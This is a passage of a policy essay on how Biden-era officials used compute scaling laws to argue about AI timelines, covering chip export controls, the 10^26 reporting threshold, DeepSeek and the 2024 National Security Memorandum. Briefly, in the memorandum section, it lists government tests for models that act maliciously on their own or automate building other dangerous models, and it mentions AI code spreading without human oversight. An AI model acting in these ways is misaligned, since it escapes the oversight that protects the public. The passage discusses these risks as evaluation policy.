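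The evidence doesn't support attributing the forecast to the security staff as a whole either. Sullivan, who ran that staff, treated powerful AI as a possibility. Watson, who spoke for it after Geneva, described a fairly ordinary diplomatic meeting about risk. Neuberger, one of its most senior members, isn't known to have given any date. The remaining explanation is that a few advisers held the forecast, and only Buchanan stated it within weeks of leaving. Chhabra probably agreed with him but didn't give a public forecast until much later.

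A few advisers can still have a large effect on policy if the people above them share a broader goal. Biden could want the United States to stay ahead in what might be the most consequential technology ever without knowing when AGI would arrive.

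## Computing power as the officials' reason to expect rapid progress

The few advisers who forecast powerful AI relied mainly on the theory that AI would improve predictably as companies trained it with more and better chips. If so, anyone who could project the growth of computing power could roughly project the growth of AI's abilities. The theory had a good record by 2023, but it couldn't predict when AGI would arrive, so officials who wanted a date had to add their own judgement.

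### "The AI Triad" and the first scaling laws

In August 2020 Buchanan published "The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy" at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET summarizes the paper's argument as "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." A government can try to strengthen each part of this triad at home or deny it to a rival. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but advanced chips come from a few factories, so computing power is the easiest of the three to withhold.

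Some critics of the AI industry agreed that computing power was central to AI. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) cites Buchanan's paper and calls compute "a core dependency" of large-scale AI, although its proposals are about antitrust, data and labour policy.

Buchanan made the case to a wider audience that summer in *Foreign Affairs*. His article (also available as Al Majalla's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*) cites an OpenAI estimate that the compute behind the top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018. Buchanan argued that this growth favoured the United States, because it, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China imported 84 per cent of its chips. He suggested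 restricting exports of chips or of the machines that make them, two years before the administration did both. He also warned that the controls could have diminishing returns, since Chinese chipmakers might grow faster without Western competition.

In 2020, Buchanan was arguing about competitive advantage, and the article does not mention AGI. Its examples of what computing power had achieved were modest, such as GPT-3's ability to answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write stories.

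Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) provided the technical evidence in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison. This was important for policy because a rival with good engineers and few chips could have taken the lead if clever design had mattered most.

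### From chips to a projection

The relationship between loss and compute is a power law. When a company divides its compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to

compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent reduction requires ten times as much again. Progress therefore depends on compute growing exponentially.

The compute needed to train a model is roughly

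6 × parameters × training tokens

During training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per token.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the advice on how to use this compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a company with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Chinchilla outperformed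 Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, on a wide range of tasks while using almost the same compute.

This made the subtitle of Buchanan's article, "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance", look too simple. But it didn't weaken his case for controlling chips, because training on more data also takes more compute.

The last step is to project how fast compute will grow. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the largest models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Improving chips also gave companies more calculations per dollar, so compute rose faster than spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these trends, estimates in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that compute grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. It also estimates that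 OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year from that point, it will increase about 410-fold (4.5^4) in four years. Training the largest model of 2027 would then take about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Year | Growing 4-fold a year | Growing 4.5-fold a year | Growing 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
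| 2025 | 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

Officials had less evidence when they arrived in January 2021. Epoch AI found that a forecaster using data from before GPT-3 could have projected that training compute would grow by a factor of three to seven each year. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, those rates imply between 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 fell within that range, but the top is about 11 times the bottom.

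Some of Buchanan's former colleagues thought the growth was about to stop. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a CSET report, noted that the compute used for the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months. If that pace continued and prices stayed constant, by June 2026 the largest model would cost more than the US economy produced in a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most, and advised the government to concentrate on attracting and keeping talented researchers.

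Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend in training compute would not continue. It would have required a model of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, and GPT-4, released more than a year later, used less than a quarter of that. But compute still grew at least fourfold a year, which was enough for large improvements, so the slowdown didn't force companies to look for a different approach. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI* later cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. The survey is a good argument for funding universities, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because most researchers never train one.

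### The step from lower loss to AGI

In the example, compute grows 410-fold between 2023 and 2027. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, this would reduce the model's loss by about 26 per cent, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the model could do an accountant's job.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They also found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by that point. GPT-4 was well past it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years. The general pattern had held, but researchers had revised the equations.

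A small improvement in accuracy on each step of a job could take an AI assistant from nearly useless to fairly useful. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about 8 per cent of these jobs correctly, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 61 per cent. But the scaling laws aren't enough to predict when that improvement will happen, because a forecaster also needs to know how many steps real jobs take, how easily people can correct mistakes, and how loss relates to accuracy on each kind of step.

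The theory therefore gave officials good reason to expect better AI every year and to take the possibility of AGI seriously. That was enough to support Sullivan's planning assumption but not Buchanan's forecast. Buchanan could reply that he had watched successive models improve on real tasks and had a reasonable sense of what would come next. His judgement may have been good, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a scaling curve.

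### Whether the 2022 chip controls assumed powerful AI

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The limits on chips applied to those that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model requires fast connections because companies spread the work over thousands of chips. Supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions also require them, so the data-exchange condition is consistent with both the published military justification and a concern about frontier models.

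Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but could still do most of the same calculations. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used that measure in 2022 if he could do it again.

Both rules set fixed limits, so if the best American chips kept improving while China could buy only chips below the limit, China would fall further behind each year. A fixed limit makes the most sense if computing power will remain important for a long time, so the controls depended on part of the officials' theory, though not on the part about AGI. Sullivan made a similar argument publicly in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, when he said the United States should keep as large a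 lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

The best evidence that Sullivan's reasons changed is what he told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. He said the controls were originally meant to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military advantage, while leaving alone ordinary products such as gaming chips. He called this a "small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Large language models, he said, then "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard".

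If language models changed Sullivan's view of which technologies to restrict, they were probably not his main reason for the original controls. He didn't say when his thinking changed, but ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the first rule, so the change most likely came after the rule. The specialists below him probably had language models in mind throughout, since Buchanan says GPT-3 had already helped convince him and others in 2020 that computing power was decisive. None of this shows that Sullivan or the specialists thought AGI was close in October 2022.

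By 2025 Sullivan did connect the controls to powerful AI. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, mentioned a newer argument that the controls would let the United States run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan replied that this left out the question of who would develop AGI or superintelligence first. He wanted the United States to win that race and thought denying China the best chips would help.

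Labenz pointed out that the value of the controls depends on timing. He expected them to hold China back for a few years, but thought China might have built its own chip industry by 2030 if AGI had not arrived by then. Buchanan had raised the same danger in 2020. The risk is easier to accept if powerful AI is expected within a few years, because China's new factories would come too late to matter.

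Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls on it came in, partly because the rules could cover one factory but not another across the street. Buchanan said the best argument against the policy was that the government was incapable of enforcing it, though he had never heard anyone make that argument at the time. He didn't accept it, but he agreed that the office responsible for enforcement had far too little money.

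### The 10^26 reporting threshold

Biden's October 2023 executive order applied the theory to American companies by basing reporting requirements on computing power. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to share its safety tests and tell the Commerce Department about its plans and how it protected the model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Officials therefore didn't treat compute as a complete measure of danger, since a model trained with much less of it could still be a concern because of its data.

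The main threshold was five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and twice its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that December. The order was written for the next generation of models. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a company that had trained GPT-4 in early 2023 would cross the threshold about 13 months later. The administration clearly expected companies to keep scaling up, and it thought the new models might be dangerous enough that the government would want early notice.

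The reporting threshold is better evidence of concern about frontier models than the chip controls are, because rivalry with China doesn't explain why American companies should report to their own government. But it doesn't show that officials expected AGI. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack would justify a reporting rule even if it couldn't do an office job. Officials also needed a test they could apply before anyone knew what a model could do, and compute was one of the few things a company could estimate in advance.

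The threshold has become less useful in some respects. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff at Google DeepMind, explains that the order counted the compute a developer used to train the model but ignored other important uses. One of these is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In an early demonstration, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, so a distilled model could stay well below the threshold even if the larger one was far above it.

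### Cheaper algorithms and reasoning models

Ho (2026) explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better software reduces the compute a company needs to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of this effect, and all three imply that the compute required falls to between a third and a quarter of its previous level each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, argues that the fall is many times faster, though commenters dispute its method.

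Algorithmic progress makes the officials' forecast more plausible, because a forecast based only on chips would have underestimated how fast AI was going to improve. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective every year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Over four years, that is about 33,000-fold, compared with 410-fold from the growth in compute alone.

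More efficient training also makes chip controls less effective. If efficiency triples each year, a model as good as GPT-4 would need about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP by 2027, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A government that can keep a rival from training the year's most powerful models still can't stop it from matching older ones. The trend therefore supports Buchanan's expectation of rapid progress but weakens the case for the policy he based on it, unless a lead of a year or two is valuable enough in itself.

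Reasoning models posed a different challenge. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more compute for each question. According to Epoch AI's article on compute-based policies, o1 scored 77 per cent on very difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50 per cent. Epoch thinks the extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for additional ordinary training would have achieved almost nothing.

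A prediction of o1's abilities based on total training compute would have been badly wrong, so officials could no longer treat that number as a reliable guide. Buchanan's broader claim that computing power was the key to AI held up better. Reasoning training also improves with compute, and companies soon began to use much more compute for it. Epoch AI estimates that the amount was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning models also need many more chips once people start using them.

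### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Biden left office. Both performed close to the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek said V3's training run cost less than $6 million, which led many commentators to conclude that chips mattered less than the administration had thought. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

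The compute formula gives a more useful comparison than the price. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about sevenfold in the 21 months between the two releases. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but not by a wide margin.

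Buchanan gave a similar explanation to Ezra Klein in March 2025. He credited DeepSeek with talented engineers and real gains in efficiency, but he saw those gains as part of a familiar trend and thought the company still needed more computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. The $6 million figure covered only the final training run at rental prices, leaving out the earlier experiments, the staff and the cost of buying the chips.

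DeepSeek's choice of chips also complicates the argument that the controls had failed. The company said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule took effect. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had a serious gap, but it isn't evidence of whether the stricter 2023 rule would work.

Critics still have two good replies. First, scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, a version of Buchanan's own 2020 warning that controls could strengthen Chinese industry. Second, his explanation is difficult to disprove. If a Chinese company falls behind, he can say it lacks chips, and if it catches up, he can say it would have done better with more of them. A fair test needs a prediction made in advance, such as that companies with much less compute will not match the leading companies'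 models for several years in a row.

R1 partly supports both Buchanan and the critics. In a related experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained an existing model further by rewarding correct answers. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent, and Epoch AI estimates that this extra training took a fifth of the compute used to train the original model. DeepSeek made a large improvement with relatively little compute, but it had to start from a strong model that had taken much more compute to train.

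Buchanan's best defence of the controls, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is that a lead in computing power gives the United States time, and that if the country doesn't use that time, "we get zero points". This argument is compatible with DeepSeek's success, because a rival that catches up after a year has still been a year behind. It also means that the controls can't be judged only by whether Chinese models improve.

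### Compute and capability in 2025 and 2026

Training compute became a less reliable guide to which model was best after Biden's officials left. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less compute to train it, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. The same page reports that reasoning models brought as large an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models.

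Companies had practical reasons to hold back from much larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. The company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

The growth example has nevertheless held up fairly well. It implies about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, released that year, at about 5 × 10^26. For 2026 it implies 1.8 × 10^27. Companies now disclose much less, but a contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* thinks about 10^27 is a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Mythos. If that is right, compute has fallen slightly behind the projection while AI's abilities have kept improving quickly.

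The companies still treat compute as essential. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of this money pays for running models and for research, so the spending is evidence that computing power remains valuable, but not that bigger training runs are the best use of it.

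Competition with China is a harder test for the theory. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that a shortage of compute is holding back Chinese laboratories, and that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If compute alone determined what AI could do, and it grew 4.5-fold a year, a gap that size would put China about 21 months behind. Sullivan estimated in October 2026 that China was about six months behind. Comparing two data centres is a crude way to compare two countries' computing power, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or train their models to imitate American ones. But the difference suggests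 that the American advantage in chips has produced a much smaller lead than the theory alone would predict.

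## What the October 2024 National Security Memorandum assumed

The public text of National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" or give a date by which AI might match people. It does include the officials' theory about computing power and orders tests for some of the abilities that would matter most if powerful AI were close. The memorandum therefore fits Sullivan's planning assumption better than Buchanan's forecast, although few presidents would put an AGI forecast in a public directive even if their staff believed it.

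### From the executive order to the memorandum

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the memorandum. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), White House national security officials had to write guidance on adopting AI for national security and address its possible use by adversaries. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) mentions AI uses that may affect people's rights or safety, and foreign uses that threaten the armed forces or intelligence agencies. Both tasks would have been worthwhile even if AI had stopped improving in 2023.

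Officials took about a year to produce the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a broad document. It has three aims: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international rules. The first aim extends to chips, immigration, electricity and espionage. The phrase "powerful AI" appears several times without a definition, but in context it covers systems that agencies could already use or that a foreign spy could already steal, so it isn't a coded reference to AGI.

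Officials told CSIS that early American strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gives the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a huge arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme, but admits that the analogy is imperfect because the 2024 text proposes no such build-up. NSC-68 also estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, which it treated as a critical date for the United States. The public text of the 2024 memorandum contains no equivalent estimate for AI.

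The classified annex might contain an estimate of when China could build a system close to AGI. In the White House briefing before the release, an official said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", and such an estimate would belong there. Historians therefore can't conclude from the public text that nobody in the government had made one.

### Protecting AI companies from espionage

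Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that the memorandum made foreign threats to the American AI industry "a top-tier intelligence priority", which would mean more money and staff for countering them. The public text only required the NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes within 90 days. It also gave intelligence officials 180 days to list the most plausible ways a foreign power could disrupt the AI supply chain. Sullivan may have been describing a decision in the annex or the result he expected from the review.

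Biden also told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would reveal how to build advanced AI. That knowledge includes "critical technical artifacts", a new term for information that would make a model much cheaper to recreate or use. Model weights are the main example. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) that the American lead in computing power will not matter if rivals can steal the finished models. She was pleased that the term also covered other secrets, such as algorithms.

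The models of 2024 were already worth stealing, so the government had reason to want these protections even if it did not expect AGI within a few years, just as it has reason to protect jet engine designs. Anyone who did expect AGI that soon would also want them, since the weights of such a system might be the most valuable secret in the world. CSIS points out that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models that China could copy cheaply. It also notes that criminals broke into Nvidia in 2022 and took information about its chip designs, along with the passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

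The October 2024 National Security Memorandum uses much more confident language about spying than about AI progress. It says that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI innovations, a phrase that intelligence analysts reserve for a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. It says only that AI "may" continue to become more powerful. The wording may not follow the analysts' scale, but the difference probably reflects less confidence about AI progress.

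### Testing by the AI Safety Institute

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for safety testing. One official on the briefing call called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before release, publish guidance for developers on managing risks, and develop or recommend ways to measure AI's abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. It also had to report to the president within 270 days and then at least once a year.

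Agencies with classified expertise would run classified tests of AI models. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to work on tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and would eventually have to complete an initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it.

The institute's tests of the two frontier models had to cover four abilities in particular:

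- helping with cyberattacks
- speeding up the development of chemical or biological weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

The fourth is the best evidence in the text that the drafters took powerful AI seriously. An AI system that can build other dangerous systems is close to recursive self-improvement. If everyone involved had thought this ability was decades away, they would have had little reason to have a small institute test for it by April 2025. However, officials could have ordered the test as a precaution without expecting any model to pass.

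The public text also has very little about what should happen if a model had such an ability. The institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Testing was voluntary, and the 180-day target applied only if companies cooperated. They probably would have, since some already had agreements with the institute, but this also made the target fairly easy to meet.

Klein's complaint that the policies were too small also applies here. If the drafters expected that within two or three years a model could build its own successors, they should have planned what to do when someone found one. In their defence, a memorandum to government departments can't create new legal powers over private companies. But Biden had already used the Defense Production Act to obtain companies' test results, so he had at least one tool for going further.

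The institute also lacked significant funding and staff, according to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET. He counted eight deliverables that it was fully or partly responsible for, most of them far more technical than the guidance it had produced until then. Congress controls the budget, so the shortage is weak evidence about what the White House believed, but it meant the country's main civilian defence against dangerous models depended on an organisation that might not have been able to do the work.

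Caleb Withers, a CNAS researcher, was more positive. He noted that the executive order had included many one-time reports, while the memorandum told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability. He also liked the plan to measure general abilities. In his view, a key weakness of frontier models in 2024 was their failure to stay "on track" during long tasks, and overcoming it could transform hacking and weapons research. Regular tests of general ability would have let officials watch for that change without predicting when it would come.

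### Faster adoption, with limits

The orders about the government's own use of AI deal mostly with familiar bureaucratic problems. Defence and intelligence officials had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. Departments had to revise their hiring policies, speed up the approval of AI systems for secret networks, and consider large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated a computing centre. CSIS credits the White House with choosing the right problems but notes that agencies have long known about them and struggled to fix them.

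These orders make sense without any assumption about AGI. Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, argued that a lead of 18 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories would matter little if the Pentagon was five to ten years behind private companies in adopting AI. His argument would apply to any useful software. Officials on the briefing call were also fairly cautious about the models they wanted agencies to adopt. When a reporter asked about high error rates in commercial AI tools, one official said that agencies would have to accredit each system and that the current stage was for pilots and experiments.

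The companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibits agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to take humans out of decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. It also lists high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from their faces or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had 180 days to begin assessing the risks of these uses, testing the systems in realistic conditions and training their operators. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards if they would seriously obstruct critical operations.

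Most entries on the two lists concern AI as a tool in decisions that officials already make. A few are more forward-looking. The second list, for example, includes using AI as the "sole means" of producing finished intelligence analysis, and malicious software that lets AI rewrite code and spread without human oversight. A rule about AI replacing analysts would be very important if AI could do their whole job, but it also made sense in 2024, when a careless agency could have let an unreliable chatbot write its reports.

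The framework applies to all kinds of AI, including older systems such as face recognition. CSIS explains that officials kept it separate from the memorandum partly to make it easier to amend. They clearly expected AI to change faster than presidents usually rewrite directives, but people with widely different forecasts of AI progress would have expected the same.

### The "paradigm shift" and what it leaves open

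The National Security Memorandum said that a "paradigm shift within the AI field" had taken place, mostly outside government, referring to the move from specialised programs to general-purpose systems that require enormous computing power. Large language models were the clearest case. The section also mentions submarines, aircraft, space systems and cyber tools as products of earlier technological transitions. None of those could do most human mental work, so the comparison implies that AI would have great military importance without implying any particular level of intelligence.

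The shift meant that an agency might replace many tools with one. For example, a single model might translate intercepted messages, find vehicles in satellite photographs and search old reports, instead of a separate program for each job. Several agencies might share that model. The memorandum assumed that this would require new organisational structures as well as new software. These claims would hold even if AI replaced only other software and never the people who use it.

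The next paragraph of the White House text comes closest to a forecast. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". These drivers are better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. This is the theory that Buchanan and his colleagues had brought to the White House, with algorithms and data included alongside chips.

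These drivers, like the scaling laws, don't imply a date for AGI, and the memorandum concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". It has so far, but the claim was so cautious that a few years of slow progress would hardly have contradicted it.

Withers thought companies could probably train frontier models with at least 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, which implies growth of a little under fourfold a year from 2023. He concluded that it would be "reckless to fail to prepare" for dramatic advances, including in areas where existing models had been disappointing. Scharre also welcomed the passage as an important acknowledgement by the government that AI models were becoming larger and more general.

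The definitions are just as open-ended. The memorandum defines a frontier model by its performance, not by the executive order's compute threshold, so a future model could qualify with much less compute. It counts model weights as critical technical artifacts under the approach "dominant in the AI industry today", but adds that future approaches might have different ones. This allows for language models being overtaken by something else, as Marcus thinks they must be. The clause is only slight evidence of doubt about language models, because careful lawyers would have added it whatever the technical staff believed.

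### The deadlines

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only two of the tasks with deadlines in the public text were due by then, and both involved setting up groups of officials.

| Days after signing | Date | Main tasks due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities, meeting on faster visas, talent committee |
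| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Capability for classified cyber and nuclear tests, strategy on international rules |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance, study of joint AI development with allies |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute's tests, guidance and benchmarks, list of supply-chain weaknesses |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests, advice on purchasing rules |
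| 240 | 21 June 2025 | Support for AI and computing tools for biosecurity |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First annual reports from the AI Safety Institute and the main agencies |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | First joint report on making agencies' AI systems work together |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

The review of intelligence priorities, which Sullivan had presented as one of the main achievements, was due two days after Biden's term ended. The day after the memorandum's release, Vivek Chilukuri, director of the technology programme at CNAS, pointed out that every deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. He thought real change would take many years of sustained pressure from the top.

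The memorandum's one-time tasks have to be finished within 18 months. These deadlines are better evidence of how the White House manages departments than of whether it expected powerful AI very soon. Presidential directives often set short deadlines because officials tend to postpone work that has no due date.

The annual reports are better evidence of how far ahead the drafters were looking. The main agencies had to report on their progress every year for at least five years, until about 2030, so the drafters expected the same departments to be doing recognisably the same work at the end of the decade. Someone who shared Buchanan's forecast could have agreed to this requirement, because reports take little work and the government would still exist after AGI. But anyone confident that AI would do much of the agencies' analysis by January 2029 would surely have wanted a major review before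 then.

The text on immigration suggests the shortest horizon. Biden declared it a national security priority to let foreign AI experts work in the United States, but mentioned training Americans only briefly in the same passage. Constanza Vidal Bustamante, a CNAS fellow, attributed this to urgency, because a country can hire experts much faster than it can train them. The preference makes sense if the next few years are decisive, but it would also make sense without that assumption, because the AI industry had a severe shortage of skilled people.

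### How the three views read the text

| Subject | Passage that suits powerful AI arriving soon | Passage that suits ordinary adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The drivers of progress "show little sign of abating" | Nobody can predict technological change with certainty |
| Tests | Whether a model can automate the development of other dangerous models | How to address the use of models to harass or impersonate people |
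| Government use | New computing centres that can run frontier AI | One shared system in place of many specialised tools |
| Secrets | Protection for anything that makes a model cheap to recreate | Familiar methods of spying, such as insiders and research partnerships |
| Timing | The government must "urgently consider" how AI could transform its security work | Annual reports for at least five years |

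Buchanan could argue that officials who expected powerful AI put as much of that belief into the text as the other departments would accept. This is plausible, and the memorandum's focus gives it some support. CSIS notes that the text concentrates on frontier models and mostly ignores older kinds of AI. Yet Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow, observed that the military uses of frontier models were still largely unproven, and that the memorandum left out the smaller models suited to drones. If the drafters had only wanted the armed forces to adopt what already worked, drones would have been an obvious place to start, given the war in Ukraine. They must have expected frontier models to become considerably more useful than they were, though that is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI by a certain year.

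Sullivan's account explains both columns of the table. An official who thought powerful AI was distinctly possible would order tests for the extreme cases, speed up the adoption of existing systems, and avoid promising Congress or the public that any particular development was imminent. The memorandum uses "may" and "could" where a forecaster would have used "will" or "probably".

Marcus would dispute the memorandum's sentence about the drivers of progress, since he argued in March 2025 that larger models were bringing smaller gains. The AI Now Institute could point out that companies would get faster visas, easier permits and help from the intelligence agencies in return for voluntary tests. That supports its complaint that the government favoured the industry, but not its complaint that AGI was the excuse, because the memorandum justifies these measures without mentioning AGI.

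Rivalry with China explains more of the memorandum than either of those criticisms does. The text never names China, but CSIS reads most of it as a plan for competing with that country, and Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, also saw the competition as an important part of the background. The provisions on espionage, chips, immigration and military adoption all fit this explanation. The tests for autonomous behaviour fit it less well, because a model that can build other dangerous models is a hazard even if an American company made it. Some of the drafters were evidently worried about the technology itself as well as about who would own it.

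### What became of the memorandum

Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on his first day in office but left the memorandum in force. In August 2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the new administration "has not discarded" it and that he saw some evidence of the Trump White House pushing for faster adoption. On 5 June 2026, however, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the companion framework.

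Biden's memorandum had lasted a little over 19 months, more than 16 of them under Trump. All the one-off deadlines in the public text had passed by then, the last one seven weeks earlier. Agencies' reports would show how many tasks they completed, but the reports went to the president, and much of the work was classified.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the 2024 memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The second charge is hard to reconcile with the memorandum itself, in which Biden told officials to simplify purchasing so that agencies would have access to "a wide range of AI systems". Agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier. By June 2026 the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The new memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no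 company can switch off or alter a system they rely on without the government's approval.

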